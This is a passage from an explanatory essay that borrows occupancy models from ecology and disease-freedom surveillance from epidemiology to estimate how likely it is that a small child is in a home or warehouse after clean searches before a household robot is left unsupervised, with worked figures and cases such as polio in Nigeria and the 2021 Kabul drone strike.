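When the firm finds a child in a home that had a clean search the week before, the child was usually already there, and recording an arrival would be wrong. Suppose the firm checks 1,000 homes twice in one week and twice in the next, with γ at 1% and ε at 4%. In the first week, 850 homes have clean searches, including 50 with a child whom both checks missed. In the second week, the firm finds a child in about 42 of those 850 homes. Counting them all as arrivals would give an arrival rate of 4.9%, but only six of the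 children are new, and the other 36 were missed the week before.

The dynamic model separates the two by using repeated checks within each period. It assumes closure within a period but not between periods, so the repeats provide an estimate of p, and the model can then work out how many apparent arrivals were earlier misses. For a home with two clean checks in the first week, then one that finds a child and one that doesn't, the probability of the history is

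[ψ(1 − p)²(1 − ε) + (1 − ψ)γ] × p(1 − p).

The first term in the square brackets covers a child whom the firm missed and who stayed, and the second covers a child who arrived. Periods can be almost any length. Kelleher, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues reviewed 92 studies in *Twenty years of dynamic occupancy models* and found that most used years as their periods. However, one study of rodents and their predators used periods of less than a week, and one of otters compared 2003 with 2012.

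Mistaking a long period without detections for absence can have serious consequences. In 2016, Nigeria was close to being declared free of wild polio after nearly two years without a detection. That July, the virus turned up in the state of Borno, where it had been circulating undetected. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) later calculated in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* that after 23 months without a detection, the probability that the country was free of the virus was only 85%.

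### Random absences and lasting changes

Closure often fails even during a short survey. *Occupancy estimation and the closure assumption* (Rota and Fletcher, 2009) tested it with two sets of bird counts. In Montana, 71% of the species broke closure within three weeks, and in New Hampshire every species did within eight days. How much this matters depends on whether the animals come and go at random or leave for good.

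Suppose a child lives in 20% of homes but is out on one day in five, independently of other days. The model counts these absences as missed detections, so p falls but the estimate of ψ is still 20%. That is the correct share of homes where a child lives, but only 16% have a child inside on a given day. Kendall (1999), in *Robustness of closed capture-recapture methods to violations of the closure assumption*, found a similar pattern when estimating the size of animal populations. Completely random movement made the estimates less precise but did not bias them. The estimates were biased when movement depended on where the animal had been in the previous period.

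Lasting changes are worse, as a variation on the 200-home pilot shows. Each home again gets three checks, each with a 50% chance of finding a child who is there:

| Change during the pilot | Homes with a child at the first check | Homes with a child at the third check | Static model's estimate | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 20 children leave after the first check | 40 | 20 | 38 | 0.35 |
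| 20 children arrive before the third check | 20 | 40 | 38 | 0.35 |

The static model gives the same answer whether children are arriving or leaving, because it treats every failure to find them as a fault in the checks. If the children left, the estimate is almost double the number still there. The same problem occurs in gyrfalcon surveys when nests fail and the adults leave. *Accounting for imperfect detection in estimates of yearly site occupancy* (Hedlin and Franke, 2017) suggests dividing the breeding season into shorter stages with at least two surveys in each, which would at least double the fieldwork.

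If the firm repeats its checks within each stage, it can also test for closure by fitting the static and dynamic models to the same data and seeing whether allowing arrivals and departures improves the fit by more than chance would explain. *Co‐occurrence models fail to infer underlying patterns of avoidance and aggregation* describes this comparison as more appropriate than a general goodness-of-fit test, which can miss random movement and often fails with small samples. If children come for the holidays on different dates in different homes, the firm could use the model in Kendall, Hines and colleagues (2013), *Relaxing the closure assumption in single-season occupancy models*, which gives each site its own arrival and departure times. In simulations, the model removed the bias in estimated occupancy.

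Sometimes no choice of survey dates will satisfy closure, and the firm has to decide what it wants to estimate. Valente, Jirinec and Leu (2024), in *Thinking beyond the closure assumption*, tracked 41 male wood thrushes and found that about 1% moved territory each day, or roughly a quarter in four weeks. When they simulated 162 ways of surveying such birds, estimated occupancy ranged from 18% to 80%. Short surveys close together gave good estimates of occupancy at one instant, while longer surveys further apart gave good estimates for a day but were too low for the whole season. Likewise, a firm that does all its checks in one afternoon would learn more about that afternoon than about the next four weeks.

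### How often to check again

Let r again be the firm's limit on the probability of presence, and q the probability after its latest clean search. If no children leave and arrivals are equally likely on any day, the search stays valid for

t = ln[(1 − r)/(1 − q)] / ln(1 − γ)

periods. With q at 0.8% and γ at 1% a week, that is 4.3 weeks for a limit of 5%, so the firm can grant four weeks without checking again. For a limit of 1%, it is only 1.6 days.

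A longer grant needs a regular schedule. Let x be the probability that a child is present just before a round of checks, and p* the probability that the round finds a child who is there. The round comes back clean with probability 1 − xp*, so the probability that the home has no child after a clean round is (1 − x)/(1 − xp*). Arrivals before the next round multiply this by 1 − γ, where γ now covers the whole interval between rounds. Once the schedule has settled into a steady cycle, the result must equal 1 − x again. That requires 1 − xp* = 1 − γ, so

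x = γ/p*.

With one check a week and p at 0.5, the chance that a child is present rises to 2.0% before each check and falls to 1.0% after it. The longest intervals that keep the chance within the firm's limit are:

| Limit | One check each time | Five checks each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 weeks | 4.9 weeks |
| 2% | 1 week | 1.9 weeks |
| 1% | 3.5 days | 6.8 days |
| 0.1% | 8 hours | 16 hours |

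Making five checks at a time takes five times the work but doesn't quite double the interval. Single checks at shorter intervals therefore use less work overall, unless each visit takes a lot of work to arrange. The first interval may have to be shorter than the table shows if the initial search left too much doubt.

Even a perfect check can't bring x below γ, because γ is the chance that a child arrives between checks. If families will accept only one check a week, the firm can't keep x below 1%. Its only options are to shorten the interval, reduce arrivals or accept a higher limit.

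Disease surveillance has the same limit. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, estimated how sure Australia could be that it was free of polio. If one person in 100,000 were infected, a month of surveillance would have an 8.2% chance of detecting the virus. They put the monthly risk of a new introduction at about 1 in 360, based on one imported case in 30 years. After five years without a detection, the estimated probability of freedom was 96.9%. The formula gives the same figure for the long run, so further years of the same surveillance would not raise it. If only one person in a million were infected, the monthly chance of detection would be 0.9%. The probability of freedom would then be 56.5% after five years, and the formula implies that it could never exceed about 69%.

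The estimated probability of absence can depend heavily on the assumed arrival rate. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* reports on 22 years of surveillance of an island population that appeared to be free of the infection. For an infection affecting 1% of the koalas, the same surveillance record gave an estimated probability of freedom of 96.5% if the yearly chance of introduction was 1%, but 38.9% if it was 20%.

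### Arrivals that the robot causes

The firm would normally estimate γ in homes without a robot, but the robot may change γ. Neighbours' children may come round to see it, and grandparents with less housework may offer to look after a toddler more often. If the robot raises γ from 1% to 3% a week, the chance that a child is present after four weeks is 12% instead of 4.7%. With one check a week, that chance settles at 6% instead of 2%.

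Wildlife surveys can disturb the animals, a version of this problem that Otto, Bailey and Roloff (2012) discuss in *Improving occupancy estimation*. Similarly, a family that dislikes the firm's cameras might send a child to stay elsewhere during the checks and bring the child home afterwards.

Under section 36 of the UK's Online Safety Act, *Duties about children's access assessments*, a provider whose service is not treated as likely to be accessed by children must repeat its assessment at least once a year. It must also repeat the assessment before making any significant change to the service's design or operation that is relevant to the assessment, and when evidence suggests that its age checks have become less effective or that the number of children using the service has increased significantly. *Children's access assessment duties under the Online Safety Act*, a guide from the communications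 regulator Ofcom, tells providers to consider whether the service is of a kind likely to attract a significant number of children, as well as how many already use it.

The robot firm should likewise reassess before it releases, say, an update that lets the robot read bedtime stories. A check just before the update would miss the children it later attracts. The firm could first try the update in homes where an adult supervises the robot, and compare how many children arrive there and in similar homes without the update. Over four weeks, 100 homes that start without children would gain about four if γ is 1% and 11 or 12 if it is 3%, and the checks would miss some of them. A smaller trial could easily fail to show the difference.

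### Finding a child before the robot does harm

A schedule can keep the average risk low and still leave a child with the robot for days. With weekly checks and p at 0.5, a child who arrives goes unnoticed for an average of 10.5 days, with 3.5 days until the first check and another seven because some checks miss the child. This may be soon enough if the harm builds up over months, such as a child's growing attachment to a chatbot, but it is far too slow for a robot that carries hot water.

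The alternative is continuous detection, in which the robot looks for children while it works and stops when it finds one. Its average performance can be misleading. If software monitored the camera around the clock and found children at the earlier rate of 0.693 per hour, the probability that an undetected child is present would settle at about 0.009%, far below any limit in the table. But children who arrived would still go undetected for an average of 87 minutes, and the software would find only 1.1% of them within the first minute.

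For sudden harms, the firm has to start from the time available. To find 99% of children within ten seconds, a detector needs an average detection time of about 2.2 seconds. If the robot takes six of those seconds to put down a pan safely, the same detector has four seconds left and would find 84% of children in time. The tests for a child who climbs into an unlocked car also require detection after the child arrives, but the car doesn't have to finish another action before it sounds a warning.

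Continuous detection will also produce more false alarms, because it makes many more checks. A detector that checks every two seconds and is wrong 5% of the time would stop the robot about 90 times an hour. Each of these false alarms would only pause the robot briefly, though, while one in the initial search could leave the household without its robot.

The robot's own sensors can't see a child behind a closed bedroom door, and once the door opens, the detector may have very little time to find them. The firm could ask the owner every week whether any children are in the home. If it learned of a child before the robot met them, it could withdraw the grant or keep the robot out of that part of the home. If the detector breaks, the lack of detections could be mistaken for an absence of children. The robot should therefore stop whenever the detector stops reporting, and the firm should regularly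 test whether the detector still finds a child who is there.

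## When does the calculation give false confidence?

After five clean checks, the firm puts the chance that a small child is present at 0.8%. That figure assumes that every child is equally easy to find, that the checks are independent, and that nobody changes their behaviour because of the search. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true chance can be many times higher after the same five clean checks.

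### Children who are harder to find than average

Suppose that in half of the 200 homes with a small child, one check finds the child 90% of the time, because the child plays in the living room all evening. In the other half it finds the child only 10% of the time, perhaps because the child is usually asleep when the camera is running. The average is still 50%. Five checks almost never miss a child in the first group, but they miss 59% of the children in the second (0.9⁵). The overall chance of a miss is 29.5%, so the remaining probability is

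0.20 × 0.295 / (0.20 × 0.295 + 0.80) = 6.9%.

The firm would expect to overlook a child in about six homes but would actually overlook a child in 59 homes. To get below 1%, it would need 24 clean checks per home instead of five.

The first check works as well as the firm expects and misses 100 of the 200 children. But 90 of those 100 are in the group that is hard to find, so the second check finds only 18 of the 100 instead of the 50 the firm expects. Ecologists call lasting differences in how easy individuals are to find *detection heterogeneity*. Variation from one visit to the next doesn't change this calculation as long as good and bad days are independent, though it does affect how the firm should budget its time.

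A pilot would make the error worse. Most of the homes where the firm finds a child are easy ones, where most checks succeed. The basic occupancy model therefore overestimates p and underestimates how many children every check missed. The table shows what the firm should expect from its pilot of 200 homes with three checks each, if 20% of the homes have a small child and the average p is always 0.5:

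| Chance that one check finds the child | Homes where the firm finds a child | Model's estimate of ψ | Estimated chance of presence after five clean checks | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every home | 17.5% | 20.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 in half, 0.3 in half | 16.3% | 17.8% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 in half, 0.1 in half | 12.7% | 12.8% | 0.008% | 6.9% |
| 1 in half, 0 in half | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 11.1% |

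In the third row, the model estimates p at 0.78, so the firm would think that five clean checks had practically ruled out a child. The model's estimate of ψ is also too low, as MacKenzie and Royle warned. *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* (Hwang, Stoklosa and Chen, 2022) shows that ignoring differences in ψ has a less predictable effect: the estimated average can be too high, too low or neither.

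### Homes with more than one child

Some homes are easier because more children live there. If a check finds any one child with probability d, and siblings are independent, it finds at least one of N children with probability

1 − (1 − d)^N.

When d is 0.3, p is 30% for one child, 51% for two and 66% for three. Suppose 120 of the 200 homes have one small child, 60 have two and 20 have three. The average p is 0.40, and using it gives a 1.9% chance that a child is present after five clean checks. The true chance is 2.7%, and most of the homes the firm overlooks have only one child. This error is modest compared with the one in the previous example.

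Royle and Nichols (2003) built an occupancy model on this formula in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*. They assumed that the number of animals per site follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if animals were scattered at random, so the model needs to estimate only the average number of animals per site and the chance of detecting a given animal. In every situation they simulated, the basic model's average estimate of occupancy was too low.

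They also used the model on birds at 50 stops along a route in New Hampshire, where one observer had visited each stop 11 times. The model fitted the data better than the basic model for all five species. Estimated occupancy rose from 42% to about 49% for the hermit thrush and from 84% to 89% for the American redstart, but fell slightly for the wood thrush, from 90% to 89%.

The estimate depends on the assumed distribution. When Royle and Nichols replaced the Poisson distribution with one that allows bird numbers to vary more, the estimates became unstable. For the wood thrush, the model implied an average of almost 30 birds per stop, which they considered impossible.

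Other attempts to allow for heterogeneity have had similar trouble. In *N$_c$-mixture occupancy model* (2023), several models fitted the data on two bird species about equally well but gave conflicting estimates. *Bayesian Non-Parametric Detection Heterogeneity in Ecological Models* (2020) reports simulations in which a model with three groups of sites estimated occupancy at above 99% when the true figure was 70%. A more flexible model in the same study stayed close to 70%, but with a wider range of uncertainty. A firm whose models fit equally well but give different answers should therefore report the whole range of estimates.

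### Children whom no check can find

Some children may have no chance of being found, such as a baby who stays in a bedroom without a camera and whose grandparents leave her off the questionnaire. Let u be the share of present children whom the firm's checks could never find. The checks always miss these children, and they miss each of the others with probability (1 − p)^K, so the overall chance of a miss is

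u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^K.

As the firm adds checks, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. Putting u into Bayes' theorem as the chance of a miss gives the lowest value that the remaining probability can approach:

ψu / (ψu + 1 − ψ).

If u is 5%, this floor is 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%. The checks can never find ten of the 200 children, so even after thousands of checks, 810 homes have a clean search and ten of those homes have a small child.

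The table compares this case with the earlier ones. It gives the chance that a child is present after each number of clean checks:

| Clean checks | p = 0.5 for every child | 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 5% can't be found, 0.5 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
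| 40 | practically 0 | 0.2% | 1.2% |

If the firm keeps looking, it will eventually find the children who are merely hard to find, but it needs a different kind of check for those its current checks can't find.

The pilot can't detect these children. Suppose 50 of its 200 homes had a small child, and ten of those children were impossible to find. The firm should then expect the same results as if 40 homes had a child and all 40 could be found. It would estimate ψ at 20% when the true value was 25%, and the floor would be 6.3%.

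Rearranging the formula gives the largest u that is compatible with a limit r on the remaining probability:

u = r(1 − ψ) / [ψ(1 − r)].

With ψ at 0.20, u can be at most 4.0% under a limit of 1%, and at most 0.4% under a limit of 0.1%. The firm could test this in homes where it knows there is a child, by repeating its checks until it finds the child or gives up. To be 95% confident that u is below 4%, it would have to test about 73 homes and find the child in every one. For 0.4%, it would need about 750 homes. The tests would still underestimate u if the families who volunteer have nothing to hide.

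The same formula applies to a fault that disables every check in a home, such as a software error that corrupts all the recordings. If 5% of homes have such a fault, the floor is again 1.2%.

### Repeated looks by the same camera

The formula (1 − p)^K assumes that each check is an independent chance to find the child. In *A goodness‐of‐fit test for occupancy models with correlated within‐season revisits*, Wright, Irvine and Rodhouse (2016) argue that this assumption is untenable when ecologists leave cameras or sound recorders running for days or weeks and count each stretch as a separate survey. An animal that is out of range in one stretch is likely to be out of range in the next.

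Suppose that each check after the first has a 50% chance of simply repeating the previous result, because the child is still in the same room and the camera is still pointing the same way. Otherwise, it has a fresh 50% chance of finding the child. After a miss, the next check then misses 75% of the time, so the chance that all five miss is

0.5 × 0.75⁴ = 15.8%.

The remaining probability is 3.8% instead of 0.8%, and the five checks provide only as much evidence as about 2.7 independent ones. If each check had an 80% chance of repeating the previous result, the remaining probability would be 7.6%, and the five checks would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. One remedy is to make p in the model depend on the previous check's result. Leaving more time between checks or changing the method reduces the dependence itself.

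### The 2021 drone strike in Kabul

Checks can also depend on one another because the people making them share a belief. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten Afghan civilians, including seven children. The strike team had watched the target, a white Toyota Corolla, for about eight hours and believed it was about to be used in an attack on US forces at the airport.

The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The full report is classified. A one-page summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), states that the team's assessment of who was in the target area was inaccurate. It attributes the civilian deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and it found no violation of law.

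*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. According to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*, Said explained that once people consider someone suspicious, they see everything that person does afterwards "through that lens". Eight hours of observations interpreted this way are much weaker evidence than eight hours of independent observations.

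The surveillance had also followed the car, which is different from searching the place where the missile hit. According to a U.S. Central Command (2021) press briefing, the car backed into the last compound at 4:51 p.m. and the missile struck at 4:53 p.m. The team was convinced that the area was clear of civilians and reported two adult men. When it reviewed its footage after reports of civilian casualties, it found a few partly hidden forms moving briefly in the compound.

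Said's review found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. Nobody on the team noticed the child at the time. Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes Said as saying that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for one.

The review recommended adopting procedures to reduce confirmation bias, sharing information better during an operation and reassessing how teams check for civilians before a strike. Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that Said also suggested a "red team", someone in the room who would push back by pointing out that suspicious activity could also be harmless.

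An employee of the robot firm who has read that the owner has no children could easily mistake a small figure on the sofa for a cushion, and make the same mistake again in the next clip. The firm could give the footage to a second reviewer who knows neither the owner's answer nor the first reviewer's result. It should ask that reviewer to look for a child, since someone checking whether the robot can move around safely may not notice one.

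### People who react to the search

A search can also make people harder to find. Ahizi, Kouman and colleagues (2021), in *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians*, tested whether this happens with crocodiles. They searched 38 sites in Côte d'Ivoire on three or five consecutive nights, using lights to spot the reflection from the animals' eyes. They measured wariness by the share of crocodiles that went under water before anyone could identify them.

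Repeated surveys generally did not make either species warier. The slender-snouted crocodile was warier on the fourth visit, but one such result among about ten comparisons could easily have occurred by chance. The estimated chance of detection fell a little between the first and fifth visits, from 0.80 to 0.67 for the slender-snouted crocodile and from 0.85 to 0.77 for the West African crocodile. The surveyors found the slender-snouted crocodile at only ten sites, so the study could have missed a moderate reaction.

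Even if the decline is real, it matters little for these animals. Five visits would miss the slender-snouted crocodile about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.03% if detection had stayed at 0.80. A decline matters more when detection starts out low. If the firm's p started at 0.5 and fell by 0.1 with each check, five clean checks would leave a 3.6% chance that a child is present.

Families also have reasons for hiding that crocodiles don't. After one refusal or awkward phone call, an owner who wants the robot knows what the firm is looking for. The firm can check for this by comparing detections on the first, second and third checks of its pilot. If nothing changes, 60 detections should split into about 20 per check. A pattern such as 30, 20 and 10 would suggest that children are hiding or leaving. Surprise checks some weeks later could help distinguish hiding from leaving, because a hidden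 child may be back in view by then.

### Can correcting for missed detections make things worse?

Some statisticians have concluded that unequal detectability undermines the whole method. *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models* (Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly, 2013) starts with records of two small birds in patches of Australian woodland surrounded by pine plantations of different ages. Observers visited each patch twice per survey. For the scarcer bird, the yellow-rumped thornbill, the model's estimates varied greatly between surveys, with some at zero and others at one.

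Welsh and colleagues then simulated surveys in which birds occupied the same share of patches whatever the age of the pines, but were easier to detect near older pines because more birds were there. The occupancy model tended to wrongly estimate that birds occupied more of the patches near older pines. An ordinary regression that ignored missed detections made almost the same mistake. Surveying more patches did not solve the problem. Welsh and colleagues argue that surveyors can't correct for it, because they would need to know how many birds they had failed to detect. The data therefore can't show whether the corrected or the uncorrected estimate is closer to the truth.

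Guillera-Arroita and colleagues replied in 2014 that this result came from an extreme case. In two of the five age groups, the chance of detecting the birds on one visit was below 5% in more than 22% of the occupied patches, while in other patches detection was almost certain. Even then, the occupancy model did slightly better than the uncorrected estimate, with a mean squared error of 0.028 compared with 0.032 for 55 patches and two visits. The model did clearly better when they kept the same average detection probabilities but reduced the differences between patches.

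They also worked out that, in large samples, both methods underestimate occupancy by the same amount if p is 1 at some occupied sites and 0 at the others. As the differences between sites shrink, the model's error falls faster than the other method's and reaches zero when p is the same everywhere. Likewise, in the robot firm's pilot, the corrected and uncorrected estimates are both 10% in the most extreme case, but 20% and 17.5% when every child is equally easy to find.

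In a short rejoinder, *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2015) agreed that surveyors should not simply ignore missed detections. But they pointed out that they had given a counterexample to the belief that the correction always works, which examples of it working can't refute. They repeated that surveyors can't tell from their data whether the correction works in their case.

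The reply is more persuasive as practical advice for estimating ψ. In a large sample without false alarms, the corrected estimate is never below the share of homes where the firm found a child. Both figures are too low when children are easier to detect in some homes than in others, so the corrected estimate is at least as close to the truth. The firm can treat the corrected estimate as a minimum, except in small samples.

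But the critics are right that the data can't show how far the truth lies above that minimum. This matters more for the robot firm than for most ecologists, because the firm needs to know the chance that a child is present after a clean search, while the dispute is mainly about occupancy. That chance depends mostly on the children who are hardest to find. When p is 0.9 for half of the children and 0.1 for the rest, the model's estimate of ψ is about two-thirds of the true value, but its estimate of the chance that a child is present after five clean checks is almost 900 times too low.

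Welsh and colleagues suggest measuring detection where the truth is known, as other researchers have done by playing recorded bird calls through loudspeakers. A firm could follow this advice as well as that of Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, who recommend better survey design and models that allow for heterogeneity.

### Tests that the firm can run

In the simplest test, the firm uses the ordinary pilot data to compare how many homes had one, two and three detections against the fitted model's predictions. If p is 0.9 for half the children and 0.1 for the rest, the firm should expect about 5, 5 and 15 homes, while the basic model would predict about 3, 10 and 12. A chi-squared test, which checks whether such differences are larger than chance would explain, would detect the problem only a little over half the time in a pilot of this size.

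Larger data sets make poor fit easier to see. In *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, 74% of the basic models and 41% of the Royle-Nichols models failed a fit test on simulated bird surveys with 20 visits. A third kind of model, which lets p vary more freely between sites, never failed. Even when a model fits well, there may still be children whom the checks never find.

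Homes where the firm knows there is a child provide a stronger test. Suppose the firm makes ten checks in each of 40 such homes. If p is 0.5 everywhere, there should be fewer than one home, on average, where the checks find the child at most once. If p is 0.9 in half of the homes and 0.1 in the rest, there should be about 15. The firm should examine the homes where its checks keep failing, since those homes may share a problem it can fix, such as a camera that faces away from the stairs.

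The order of the results in these homes can reveal dependence between checks. If each check has a 50% chance of repeating the previous result, a check finds the child 75% of the time immediately after a detection, but only 53% of the time four checks after one. If children are easier to detect in some homes than in others, results in the same home also tend to match, but the gap between checks makes no difference. For example, if p is 0.9 in half of the homes and 0.1 in the rest, a check finds the child 82% of the time after any earlier detection. Wright and colleagues developed a formal test for correlated repeat visits, which the firm could use on its pilot data.

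The firm can also test its final answer directly by auditing some of the homes it has cleared. Suppose it picks 100 homes at random from those with five clean checks and searches them with a method that finds almost every child. If the 0.8% is right, the firm should find a child in about one home, and it has less than a 5% chance of finding children in three or more. If the true figure is 6.9%, it should find a child in about seven homes, and it has a 97% chance of finding children in three or more.

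The audit must be able to find children whom the ordinary checks miss. A long visit that covers every room and a conversation with a second adult in the household might find them.

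## What can be concluded about many environments at once?

Even if an audit confirms the 0.8% figure, it applies to a single cleared home, and the firm has about 806 cleared homes. About six of them have a small child whom all five checks missed. If the homes are independent, the chance that none of the 806 has a child is 0.99225^806, or about 0.2%. The firm will therefore almost certainly leave a robot unsupervised in a home with a small child, even though this is very unlikely in any particular home.

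| Cleared homes | Expected number with a child | Chance that none has a child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 806 | 6 | 0.2% |

The firm doesn't know which six homes these are. One more check in all 806 would find about three of the children.

If ψ and p are right, there is a 96% chance that the number of missed children is between 2 and 11. But an error in p shifts the estimate for every home in the same direction, so it doesn't average out as the fleet grows. If p is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the firm should expect to miss a child in about 16 homes.

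To have a 95% chance of missing no child in any home, the firm would need 12 checks per home, or 16 if it had 10,000 homes. This works only if the checks can find every child.

### Searching a sample of sites

Sometimes the firm can't search every site. Suppose it also wants to use robots in 10,000 warehouses that are closed to the public. It expects no small children there, but a caretaker's family might live in one, or an employee might bring a child to work.

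Veterinary epidemiologists have a similar problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal. Epidemiologists instead choose a low level of infection, called the *design prevalence*, and calculate how likely their survey is to find at least one case if the disease is present at that level.

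Let P be the design prevalence and S the probability that the search of an occupied site finds someone. A randomly chosen site is occupied with probability P, so its search finds someone with probability PS. If the firm searches n sites, all the searches find no one with probability (1 − PS)^n. The confidence is therefore

1 − (1 − PS)^n.

With five checks per warehouse and p at 0.5, S is about 0.97. If P is 1%, the firm has to search 308 warehouses for 95% confidence. Finding no child in any of them would support the claim that fewer than 1% of the warehouses are occupied, but almost 100 warehouses could still have a child in them.

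A stronger claim requires a much larger sample:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Warehouses to search |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% are occupied | 61 |
| Fewer than 1% are occupied | 308 |
| Fewer than 0.1% are occupied | About 2,670 |
| None is occupied | 9,807 |

The last two rows account for the sample being a large share of the 10,000 warehouses. If only one warehouse has a child, the firm finds the child only if it searches that warehouse and the search succeeds. To be 95% sure of finding that child, the firm has to search 98% of the warehouses.

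Searching many sites briefly is a more efficient way to support a claim about the group than searching fewer sites thoroughly. One check in each of 598 warehouses gives the same 95% confidence as five checks in each of 308, which is 1,540 checks in total. The thorough plan makes sense only if getting into a warehouse takes much more effort than checking it.

The 95% is the chance that the survey would have found a child if 1% of the warehouses were occupied. Reading it as the chance that fewer than 1% are occupied would be the inverse fallacy again. Suppose the firm considers only two possibilities before the survey: no warehouse has a child, or 1% of them do. If it thinks these are equally likely, a clean survey leaves a 4.8% chance that 1% are occupied. If it starts out 90% sure that 1% are occupied, a clean survey still leaves a 31% chance.

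The confidence also depends on S, which may be much lower in practice than in a laboratory. Classical scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats. Under European Union law, a country that wants to be recognised as having a negligible risk of it must test enough animals each year for 95% confidence at a design prevalence of 0.1%. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* (Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues, 2024) assessed one such application for the European Food Safety Authority. In 2017, Slovenia tested 2,783 of its roughly 8,800 eligible animals. With the laboratory sensitivity of 99.6%, the confidence was 97.3%. It fell to 95.0% with a sensitivity of 90%, and to 77.0% with a sensitivity of 50%.

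Studies of infected goat herds had found sensitivities of only 47%, 53% and 64%, partly because the test examines a part of the brain that the disease may not have reached yet. There were no such figures for sheep, which made up most of the animals tested. Di Piazza and colleagues concluded that Slovenia had met the standard every year if the sensitivity was at least 90%, but in no year if it was 70% or below.

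### Scenario trees

A firm may have evidence besides its own searches, such as reports from security guards. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a way to combine such sources using *scenario trees*. A scenario tree sets out the steps by which a surveillance system could detect an infected animal or, in this case, an occupied warehouse.

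Suppose that one warehouse in ten has living quarters, and that these warehouses are ten times as likely as the others to have a child. The tree branches three times:

- *Risk group*: 10% of warehouses have living quarters and 90% do not.
- *Presence*: a child is present in 5.3% of the first group and 0.53% of the second, which keeps the overall rate at the design prevalence of 1%.
- *Detection*: the search finds a child who is present with a probability of 0.97.

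Multiplying the probabilities along each branch that ends in a detection gives 0.0051 for warehouses with living quarters and 0.0046 for the others. Their sum, 0.0097, is the chance of finding a child when searching one randomly chosen warehouse, which is the same PS as before. The tree is useful when the firm searches one group more than the other, or when detection is harder in one group.

The firm draws a separate tree for each source of evidence and multiplies the chances that each finds nothing. Suppose guards visit all 10,000 warehouses but have only a 2% chance of noticing and reporting a child in an occupied one. If 100 warehouses are occupied, the chance that the guards report nothing is 0.98^100, or 13%. The firm's own survey of 308 warehouses has a 5% chance of finding nothing. The chance that both find nothing is about 0.7%, so the combined confidence is 99.3%. Very weak evidence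 can therefore help a lot if it covers every site.

A companion case study applied the method to classical swine fever in Denmark. In 2005, Danish abattoirs supplied 25,332 blood samples from adult pigs in 3,528 herds, and none had antibodies to the virus. The model assumed that 5% of the pigs in an infected herd would be infected, and tried three design prevalences for herds:

| Share of herds infected | Chance of detection in one month | Probability of freedom after a year |
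|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 86% | 100% |

The figures in the last column are rounded. In the first row, the probability that all twelve months of surveillance would miss the disease is 0.82^12, or 9%. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of freedom from disease of about 92%, close to the reported figure. The same blood samples therefore almost rule out an infection in one herd in 100 but leave some doubt about an infection in one herd in 1,000.

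Multiplying each source's chance of a miss is valid only if the sources fail independently. Polio reappeared in Nigeria in 2016 after almost two years without a detection. Surveillance there relied on reports of paralysed children and on sewage samples. Nightingale and colleagues calculated a 75% probability that Nigeria was free of polio using the reports alone, 65% using the sewage alone and 85% using both. But the virus had survived in Borno, where conflict made some areas inaccessible. The model treated the two kinds of surveillance as independent, although conflict can disrupt both. A locked part of a warehouse could similarly cause both the guards and the firm's searchers to miss someone.

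The 85% also depended on the design prevalence, which was one infection per 100,000 children in at least one of Nigeria's 774 districts. At one in 10,000, the model would have given a high probability of freedom by mid-2015, about a year before the virus was detected. A firm should therefore choose its design prevalence before the search and not raise it afterwards to get a reassuring answer.

### Searching high-risk sites first

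If a child is more likely to be in a warehouse with living quarters, the firm can search those warehouses first. Under the tree's assumptions, searching 58 of them gives the same 95% confidence as searching 308 warehouses chosen at random. In Denmark, focusing pig surveillance on adults and on herds from South Jutland made it 1.4 to 1.9 times as sensitive as a representative sample would have been.

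The saving disappears if the assumed risk factor is wrong. If living quarters make no difference, searching 58 warehouses gives only 43% confidence.

*Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* (Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues, 2011) describes a survey of Swiss cattle farms that limits this danger. The goal was 99% confidence of detecting infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, a viral disease, if 0.2% of farms had it. The survey first took 1,158 farms at random, enough for 90% confidence without any assumptions about risk. It then added 83 farms with several risk factors, such as buying many cattle or lying near the border. These gave 90% confidence on their own, so the two samples together have a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of missing the disease.

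The total was 1,241 farms, compared with 2,259 for an ordinary random survey, and the cost fell from about €965,000 to €581,000. The saving was only 8% for a second disease, enzootic bovine leucosis, which had fewer and weaker risk factors.

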